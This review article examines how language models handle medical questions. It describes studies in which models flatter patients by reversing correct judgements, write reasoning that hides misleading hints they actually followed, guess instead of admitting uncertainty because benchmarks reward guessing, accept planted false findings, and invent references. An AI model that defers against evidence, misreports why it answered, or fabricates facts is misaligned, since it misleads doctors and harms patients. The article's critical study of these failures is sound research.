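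The large models differed more when patients contradicted the evidence. In one case, a patient firmly denied drinking, although blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 reversed 9 of its 33 correct judgements in these cases, and DeepSeek reversed 2 of 34. GPT-5 also corrected 5 earlier mistakes, so its score fell only from 33 to 29 out of 40. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they did not compare versions of the model with and without that training.

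## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

When a patient's denial of drinking leads GPT-5 to drop a correct judgement, the obvious way to find out why is to read the reasoning it wrote. Researchers call the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer a chain of thought. A doctor can read it without knowing about artificial neurons or saliency maps.

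A model's written reasoning can sound right and still misdescribe what happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, added 36 and 59. It used some features that calculate and others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

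That explanation was plausible, meaning that an informed reader would find it convincing, but it was not faithful, because it did not reflect what caused the answer. The radiology reports that models wrote for missing X-rays were plausible in the same way. Under the definition Barez and colleagues use, a faithful explanation identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors led to the decision. It can leave out the arithmetic of individual neurons.

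Researchers often overlook the difference between a model's written reasoning and its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning accurately describing the computation.

### Two routes to an answer and two texts to read

Written reasoning can affect an answer because each token that a model writes becomes part of its input. By the time the model reaches its answer, the input contains both the question $x$ and the reasoning $c$. The question can therefore influence the answer $y$ by two routes:

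$$x \rightarrow y \qquad\qquad x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A language model's written reasoning is at least part of the cause of its answer if the model could not reach the answer without it. If the model would give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained, the answer comes directly from the question. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it.

Reasoning models first write a long working text, called the reasoning trace, and then a shorter response that contains the answer and usually some explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full trace, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). Hospitals and outside researchers that use these companies' models can read only the response, so experiments on full traces use open models, which anyone can run.

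### Removing the findings that a model cites

One way to test an explanation is to delete the evidence it cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The team then asked the question again once for each step, with only that step's quotation replaced by "[REDACTED]".

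They call the average share of steps whose removal changed the answer the causal density:

$$\text{causal density} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{T_1} + \frac{k_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions. For the first question, $T_1$ is the number of steps the model gave and $k_1$ is the number of those steps whose removal changed its answer, and so on for the other questions. If a model gives four steps and only one changes its answer when removed, it scores 0.25 on that question. The averages were 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so about nine in ten removals did not change the answer.

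Afolabi and colleagues take this to mean that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. They also argue that removals helped more often than they harmed, because 31% of removals corrected ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong and only 5% spoiled it when it was right. But ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so on average it lost about 4.6 right answers per removal and gained about 2.5, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Accuracy also fell from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini.

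One of the team's published examples shows a more basic problem with the test. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair, and a blood smear shows white cells with large bubbles full of microbes. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The team first deleted the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so even a model whose explanation was perfectly faithful would have had no reason to change its answer.

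### Why an unchanged answer proves little

The same difficulty arises whenever a case contains more evidence than the diagnosis needs. Suppose a patient has three abnormal blood sugar results, each high enough on its own to indicate diabetes. A model adds 4 points for each abnormal result, subtracts 3 from the total, and diagnoses diabetes if the score is above zero.

| Abnormal results left in the question | Score | Diagnosis |
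|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | Diabetes |
| Two | 5 | Diabetes |
| One | 1 | Diabetes |
| None | −3 | No diabetes |

Removing any one result lowers the score to 5 but doesn't change the diagnosis, so the causal density is 0. But the model uses all three results equally, with a Shapley value of 4 for each. An explanation that cited all three would be completely faithful and still get the worst possible causal density. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on influence, and they recommend removing several together.

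Chance can push the score in the opposite direction, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. When Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a small open model the same questions again, 20.5% of its right answers became wrong. The commercial models may vary less, but the removal experiment had no control in which unchanged questions were repeated, so some of the 10% may be due to chance.

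Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Most of the models were small or already old, such as GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM. Each model named about five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team removed them from the question one at a time. With $C$ for the set of concepts, $A(q)$ for the original answer and $A(q \setminus c)$ for the answer without concept $c$, the causal faithfulness score is

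$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\big|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}\big|}{|C|}$$

In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart, and her mother took lithium early in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five factors: unusual physical features, heart defects, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The answer changed when the team removed the heart defects, DiGeorge syndrome or the underactive parathyroid gland, but not when they removed either of the other two, so the score was 3/5 (0.60).

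However, the case description does not name DiGeorge syndrome or an underactive parathyroid gland. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the team deleted to remove those two concepts. If the text barely changed, the new answers may be due to chance.

Across the six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The score was lower for right answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398), and lower for easy questions than for hard ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suspect that the models reach many right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

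Redundant evidence explains the pattern at least as well. In the diabetes example, if a patient has only one abnormal result, removing it changes the diagnosis, so causal faithfulness is 1. It is 0 for the clear case, even though the model applies the same rule to both. The measure therefore partly reflects how close the model was to giving a different answer. Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among the limits of their test.

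If removing a finding from the question changes the answer more often than asking the same question again does, the answer depended on those words. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need them, but it may still have used them. Both teams edited the question and not the reasoning, so they tested whether models cite findings that affect the answer, but not whether the written steps led to it.

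### Editing the reasoning itself

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* tested the written steps more directly. The team cut a model's chain of thought short, deleted or reordered its steps, or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The nine standard open models also did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning.

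In another test, the team changed a clinical detail in the question and checked whether the reasoning changed too. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", the small model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Across 11 open models and thousands of such edits, the new detail was missing from the reasoning and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

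Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually reasonable. Two physicians checked a sample of 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of them, both judged that the correct answer had not changed or that the case was ambiguous, and they never agreed that an answer had clearly changed. The reasoning also doesn't need to mention every new detail, since a patient's age, for example, may be irrelevant to the question. The mountain sickness example is more worrying because the reasoning was about a different illness from the one in the question.

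The study calls reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling the reasoning unfaithful, which also means that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning can still contain sound medical arguments that help a reader check the conclusion.

Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the team did not store the reasoning of the three commercial models it tested. The models also still had the original question when they continued from altered reasoning, so they could solve it again from the beginning. Multiple-choice questions may be an especially poor test of whether written reasoning matters, because a model that can answer directly doesn't need to write anything down. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a short note without experiments, distinguishes reasoning that a model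 has to write out to solve a hard case from reasoning that it writes out without needing to. On that view, longer and harder cases could give different results. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of ways to score clinical reasoning, found that faithfulness was the weakest area, with only one clinical removal study, which also used multiple-choice questions.

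### Hints that point to the wrong answer

Adding a misleading cue avoids the redundancy problem. If a model usually chooses B only when someone tells it that B is correct, the cue changed its answer, and a complete explanation would mention it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to their 100 questions. When the hint named the right option, the models chose it 99% or 100% of the time. When it named a wrong option, Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Wrong hints lowered accuracy from 87–91% to 13–26%. ChatGPT and Gemini did not mention the wrong hint in any of their 100 explanations, and Claude mentioned it in 51. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

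Some of this is unsurprising, because developers train these models to follow what users write, and a confident statement of the correct answer looks like information. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, and the keyword search for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones. But the typical ChatGPT explanation gave a medical argument for a wrong option with no sign that the option came from the hint.

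A less direct cue had little effect on the models. When the correct option in three example questions was always B, they wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of the test questions. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Newer models may be less susceptible to such patterns, although the earlier experiment used different tasks.

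### False evidence against a bare assertion

A real medical record is more likely to contain a false finding than a line that begins with "Hint". It may also contain an old misdiagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two kinds of influence by adding one sentence to the end of each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a particular wrong option or a bare assertion that the same option was correct. For one question, the fabricated claim was that new guidelines had shortened the period of mania needed to diagnose bipolar I disorder, and the bare assertion was that the clinical guideline gave B as the correct answer.

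The tested models were R1-14B, a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek; GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model; and GPT-5.4, a commercial model that OpenAI released in March 2026. The table shows how often each model chose the targeted wrong option.

| Model | No added sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

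GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with the fabricated evidence and to 44% with the assertion. Chance does not explain shifts of this size. On 444 questions it had answered correctly, R1-14B switched to the targeted option 5.2% of the time when the question was repeated without a cue, 69.4% of the time with the evidence, and 86.0% of the time with the assertion.

An assertion without any argument worked better than one with medical content, possibly because a model can check a false medical claim against what it learned in training, whereas a bare assertion contains nothing to check. The apparent source also mattered. Assertions attributed to an authority such as a guideline raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, unattributed ones by 53, and those attributed to the patient by only 4.

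Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence, using 1,153 questions with unattributed cues. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled each text, and its labels agreed with a person's on 97 of 100 samples. The two open models left the cue out of only 2% to 19% of their traces. The responses from these models and from GPT-5.4, whose traces are not available, mentioned the cue much less often.

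| Model | Responses that omitted the fabricated evidence | Responses that omitted the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

The contrast between traces and responses is convincing because both came from the same attempts at the same questions. The contrast between the two cues is harder to interpret because the standard for a mention differed. A text counted as mentioning the assertion only if it referred to the suggestion itself, but it counted as mentioning the fabricated evidence if it just repeated the claim, even as established medical knowledge. A response that presents an invented guideline as fact would therefore count as disclosure, although it would mislead a doctor more than a response that doesn't mention the guideline.

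How often the model had followed a cue it did not mention also depended on the cue. Among GPT-5.4's responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% had chosen its wrong answer, compared with only 2% of those that did not mention the fabricated evidence, because the model had usually ignored that evidence. A doctor who doesn't know what else was in the model's input cannot tell from such a response whether the model ignored a cue or followed it without mentioning it.

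Access to the reasoning trace made misled answers easier to detect. With guidance drawn from the same data, a smaller model that read GPT-OSS 120B's traces flagged 78% of the misled answers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with at most 32% from any model's responses.

### When an unmentioned cue takes effect

A trace can carry the cue's influence without mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the targeted wrong answer without mentioning the cue, 20 for each type of cue. At every fourth sentence, they took the trace up to that point, placed it under the same question without the cue, had the model finish it 30 times, and counted how often the model chose that wrong answer. Because the question no longer contained the cue, any increase over the model's usual rate had to come from the partial trace.

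The wrong answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the median trace with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. False evidence therefore seems to affect the model's interpretation of the case from early on, while an assertion has most of its effect near the conclusion.

This timing is suggestive at best. The team did not compare these traces with ordinary ones, in which a model may also settle on its answer late. Once a trace has stated its conclusion, the model also tends to repeat it, so an increase near the end is not very informative. All 40 traces came from one small model.

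The experiment shows that the reasoning in these traces affected the model's answers. The text made the model more likely to give the wrong answer even after the cue was removed, although it did not mention the cue that had shaped it.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

Written reasoning that carries a cue's influence into the answer without mentioning the cue is incomplete, but researchers disagree about whether it is also unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A short text cannot describe everything that happened in a network with billions of parameters, so it must leave things out. In their view, omitting a hint does not prove that the rest of the text is false.

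They measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer after question $x$ and reasoning $c$. Adding the hint turns the question into $x_h$, and the model then writes different reasoning, $c_h$. Averaged over the questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

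Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 40%. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 10% to 50%. The hint's direct effect is 30 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 40.

On general-knowledge and science questions, the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The indirect effect was above zero for all three small open models on all three sets of questions, even though Zaman and Srivastava had tried to select only reasoning that did not mention the hint. Results for two larger models were more mixed. The model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that people found, so some of the selected reasoning may have mentioned the professor.

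Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two small models, it stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the formatting or in hidden-looking data tags. They take the increase with more attempts as evidence that the models can report the hint but often leave it out for brevity. That is reasonable, but a doctor normally reads only one explanation.

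In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks the more practical question of whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, rather than whether it contains everything. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with long tasks, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues also accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who relies on it as an explanation to test its faithfulness first.

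How much an omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A developer who searches thousands of reasoning traces for signs of problems can learn a lot even if many traces leave something out. A doctor is treating one patient and usually sees only the model's response. If the model repeats a misdiagnosis from an old note and justifies it with the patient's symptoms, every symptom it cites may be real and every argument reasonable. The doctor can check all of this against the record and still not learn that the diagnosis came from the old note.

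## How models come to state medical facts that have no support

Language models can generate made-up symptoms, test results and journal references. An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is a claim that neither the model's input nor the medical evidence supports.

### Four kinds of unsupported statement

Suppose a GP uses a language model during a consultation about a cough. The model might invent a fact, warning that the patient's blood pressure tablets react badly with a common antibiotic when nobody has ever found such a reaction. Asked for evidence, it might invent a reference to a trial that nobody ran. In its write-up, it might record "chest clear" when the GP never listened to the chest. If the GP misremembers the name of a blood test and asks what a high result means, the model might repeat the mistake and invent an explanation, even though the test does not exist.

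Each kind needs a different check. A search of the medical literature would expose the invented reaction and the invented trial, but only a recording of the consultation would show that the examination never took place. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that conflict with verifiable facts from errors that conflict with the text a model was given. It also notes that models sometimes repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, so a wrong answer is not always a random guess.

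### Likely wording and rare facts

During the first phase of training, a model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the words that usually come next. Suppose that 1,000 clinical notes in the training data contain the words "on examination, the chest was", and that the next word is "clear" in 900 of them. If the model used only those words to predict the next one, it would get the lowest loss by giving "clear" a probability of 90%. A good model also uses the rest of its input, so a transcript that doesn't include an examination should lower that probability. But the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next word, not on whether a doctor listened to the chest.

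False statements in the training text worsen the problem, but removing them would not solve it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a model trained on error-free text will still produce errors. The team, most of them at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

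Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and the model has to sort them. It counts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. If $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share it sorts wrongly, and $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements among those it writes itself, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

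Here $|V|$ is the number of acceptable answers and $|E|$ the number of plausible false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies at that threshold, and the first phase of training reduces it towards zero. For a person's birthday, there are two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is only about 0.005. If $\delta$ is negligible, a model that misclassifies 15% of birthday statements will therefore write false ones at least 29% of the time. A model that cannot tell the right date from the others has to spread its probability over all of them, so most of that probability falls on wrong dates.

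How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. After the first phase of training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text. Likewise, it should make more mistakes about side effects described in a single case report than about the usual dose of paracetamol.

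The result applies to facts that follow no pattern. Many medical facts do follow one, so a model can sometimes infer a drug's effects from its chemical family. The result also describes models before developers tune them. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

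### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers could in principle tune a model to admit when it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

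$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p > \dfrac{L}{1+L}$. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

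Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. To test how such scoring affects safer models, they had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 short factual questions on general knowledge. In the safer version, each model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty.

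| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, safer version | Wrong, safer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safer version of Gemini made about a third as many errors, but it would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. A penalty of 1 point per error reverses the order for all four models. Even when the team told the models in advance that they would lose 3 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

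The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and the experiment shows that ordinary accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors. It does not show how many errors the scoring has caused, because nobody trained the same model under two scoring systems and compared the results. The right penalty is also harder to set in medicine than in a quiz. A wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong date in a history lesson, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

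When a model accepts a false premise from a user, the cause is probably the later training that teaches models to be helpful, more than guessing. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with illogical requests about common drugs, using pairs of brand and generic names for the same medicine. For example, telling patients to switch from a brand to its generic version because the brand is unsafe makes no sense when both contain the same ingredient. The models did not reliably refuse such requests, even when they had the information needed to detect the flaw.

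### Unsupported sentences in consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the largest hand-checked measurement of hallucinations on an everyday task in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, write clinical notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. They used 18 different set-ups for each transcript, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

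Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Since an average note had 29 sentences, that is roughly one major error for every five notes. Pure inventions were the most common type, with 82 cases. Another 56 were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major errors appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

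Omissions were more common. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but the reviewers judged only 17% of these omissions to be major.

The overall rate was 1.47%, but rates varied widely between set-ups. In one, the model first listed the separate facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 unsupported sentences in 25 notes, compared with 9 with a structured prompt, and accounted for more than a quarter of all the errors in the study. The best prompts reduced major errors to one or two per 25 notes, although differences between numbers this small may be due to chance.

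Asgari and colleagues, who were developing the prompts for their own product, conclude that their best notes had fewer errors than notes written by people. They took the human figure, one error and four omissions per note, from another team's earlier study, whose reviewers may have counted differently.

### Tests with planted falsehoods

Other researchers test how models respond to a planted falsehood. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated test, sign or disease. The fabrications included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). When given no warning, six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

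A prompt that warned the models about inaccurate information lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which removes chance from their answers, made no significant difference. An explanation of the fictitious test was therefore the most probable continuation, not just the result of an unlucky word choice.

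In February 2026 the same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with a different task. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains that the prompt asked each model to find medically incorrect or fabricated information, so the rate measures how often the model failed to flag false claims. The claims came from three sources: real hospital discharge notes, into which doctors inserted one false recommendation each; 140 health myths that doctors selected from social media; and invented cases that doctors checked.

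In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models missed the false claim in 46.1% of prompts with discharge notes but only 8.9% of those with myths from Reddit. GPT-4o missed 10.6% overall, while some small models missed more than 60%. Dennstädt and most other reports put the study at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the research group's own institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

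One of the researchers, Eyal Klang, concluded in that announcement that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weak support for this, because the two sets contained different claims. One discharge note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, while the Reddit myths included the use of garlic as a rectal treatment. The garlic claim is easier to recognise as nonsense, whatever the style. Another part of the study provides better evidence, because the team kept the claim the same and changed only the sentence that introduced it. Models were more likely to accept a claim if that sentence said a senior clinician had confirmed it, and less likely if it said many people believed it.

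The invented cases in the 2026 study misled models at a low rate, although similar cases had misled models most of the time in 2025. The choice of models and the task may each explain part of the difference. A model told to look for errors may be more likely to flag the invented "serum neurostatin" than a model asked for help with a patient.

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate set of questions designed to mislead models, with 4,695 dialogues and case reports. Some asked about non-existent tests or guidelines. In others, an earlier reply had already given bad advice, such as to rest at home with severe chest pain and sweating, and the patient then asked how best to rest. Physicians checked the 20,288 grading criteria, about four per answer, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, did the grading. The best of six models from the first half of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, failed 29.1%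 of the criteria overall, 16.5% in the dialogues and 34.6% in the case reports. The worst, an open Qwen3 model, failed 59.0% overall.

This rate includes failures other than unsupported statements. One question was about a tumour index that does not exist, and its criteria also required the answer to discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that correctly rejected the index but did not mention the kidneys would have failed a third of the criteria without making an unsupported statement. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the six models tested, as was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the traps. The test did not measure how serious the errors were.

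### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Test | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Write a note on an ordinary consultation | Unsupported sentences | 1.47% |
| Omar and colleagues, 2025 | Respond to a case with one invented detail | Answers that elaborated on it | 66% on average |
| The 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study | Find a false claim in a discharge note | Claims not flagged | 46.1% |
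| The same study | Find a false claim in a Reddit post | Claims not flagged | 8.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Answer despite a planted trap | Grading criteria failed by the best model | 29.1% |

The average of these five numbers is 30%, and it describes nothing. The first is a share of sentences, most of which are routine. Counted per note instead, the same 191 errors come to 42 for every 100 notes. The others are shares of answers or criteria in cases that the researchers designed to go wrong. To turn such a rate into a forecast for a clinic, someone would need to know how often real prompts contain a falsehood:

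$$\text{share of prompts that mislead the model} = \text{share with a false detail} \times \text{share of those it accepts}$$

If one prompt in 1,000 mentioned a non-existent test, a model that accepts 66% of such tests as real would do so about once in 1,500 prompts. Errors would be far more frequent if a hospital's notes were full of copied mistakes. None of these studies measured how often prompts contain such false details in practice. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, did not combine their results because the designs, models and even the definitions of a hallucination differed too much.

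The models in the table are also out of date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 still makes such errors, but significantly fewer than its predecessors. GPT-5.4, the newest model with a comparable medical result, chose the wrong option backed by fabricated evidence on only about a fifth of the questions from Linzmayer and Elhadad. Newer models therefore seem harder to mislead, though the task was again different.

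### Errors that begin with the recording

Asgari and colleagues checked notes against transcripts, so a note that repeated an error in the transcript would have passed as correct. In many clinics, a speech recognition program writes the transcript from a recording before a language model processes it. The program can write a similar-sounding word, such as "hypotension" for "hypertension", or add words that nobody spoke. Like language models, modern speech programs predict text token by token, using the audio as their input, so they may fill a pause or noise with the words most likely to come next.

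*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech program Whisper in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The paper judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or a false authority. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for a long time. This is worrying for medicine, where many patients speak with difficulty, although Whisper has changed since the test. A language model that summarises such a transcript accurately will copy the invented sentence into the note, and a reviewer who has only the transcript will find support for it.

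### Invented references

References are easy for a language model to imitate because their parts are predictable. In an invented reference, the model writes surnames common in the field, then a title in the usual style, a real journal and a recent year. Each part is likely given the ones before it, but the article does not exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong but all fitting his field, machine learning.

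Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields. Of the references, 55% from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 did not exist, and many of the real ones contained substantial errors. Both models are now obsolete, so these rates should not be applied to current ones. But the weakness had not disappeared by mid-2025. Non-existent guidelines and other false sources were among the traps that most often caught the models Lu and colleagues tested.

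The rarity of facts in the training text does not explain errors in references well. Authors, journals and libraries repeat the details of a published article, so the training text should contain most references many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database. The network keeps the general pattern of a reference in its parameters but loses the exact wording.

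### Answering from documents

If a network stores facts poorly, the obvious remedy is to connect it to a database. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents for each question, and a language model answers from them. The usual procedure has four steps.

First, software cuts a collection of guidelines, articles or patient records into short passages, and a neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers, $d$. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Second, when a doctor asks a question, the network converts it into a list $q$ in the same way, and the software computes how closely each passage matches:

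$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Third, the software pastes the question and the best few passages into the model's input. Finally, the model writes an answer, usually with a numbered citation after each claim. The right fact no longer has to be stored in the model's parameters, and the doctor can open the source.

The second step can fail if the software finds the wrong document. A question about the dose of an antibiotic for a three-year-old closely resembles a passage about the adult dose, and the similarity formula does not account for whether a guideline is still in force. If the collection does not contain the answer, the software still returns the closest passages it has. The model should then decline to answer, but a model tuned to guess may answer from memory. *CalibraRL* (2026) tries to train models not to guess by rewarding correct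 answers and justified replies of "I don't know", and discouraging wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

A model can also misread the right document. If a passage advises against a drug "unless kidney function is normal", an answer that drops the condition is wrong, even though the passage is correct and the answer cites it.

A model can mislead readers by citing a source that does not support its claim. It writes the claim from memory, then cites a passage on the same subject. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a link to a real medical page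 gives readers more reason to trust it, and they will discover the lack of support only by reading the page.

These failures add up. If the software finds the right passage 90% of the time, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time and the citation backs the claim 90% of the time, and the steps fail independently, then

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 77\%$$

of answers are sound from beginning to end, although every single step looks reliable.

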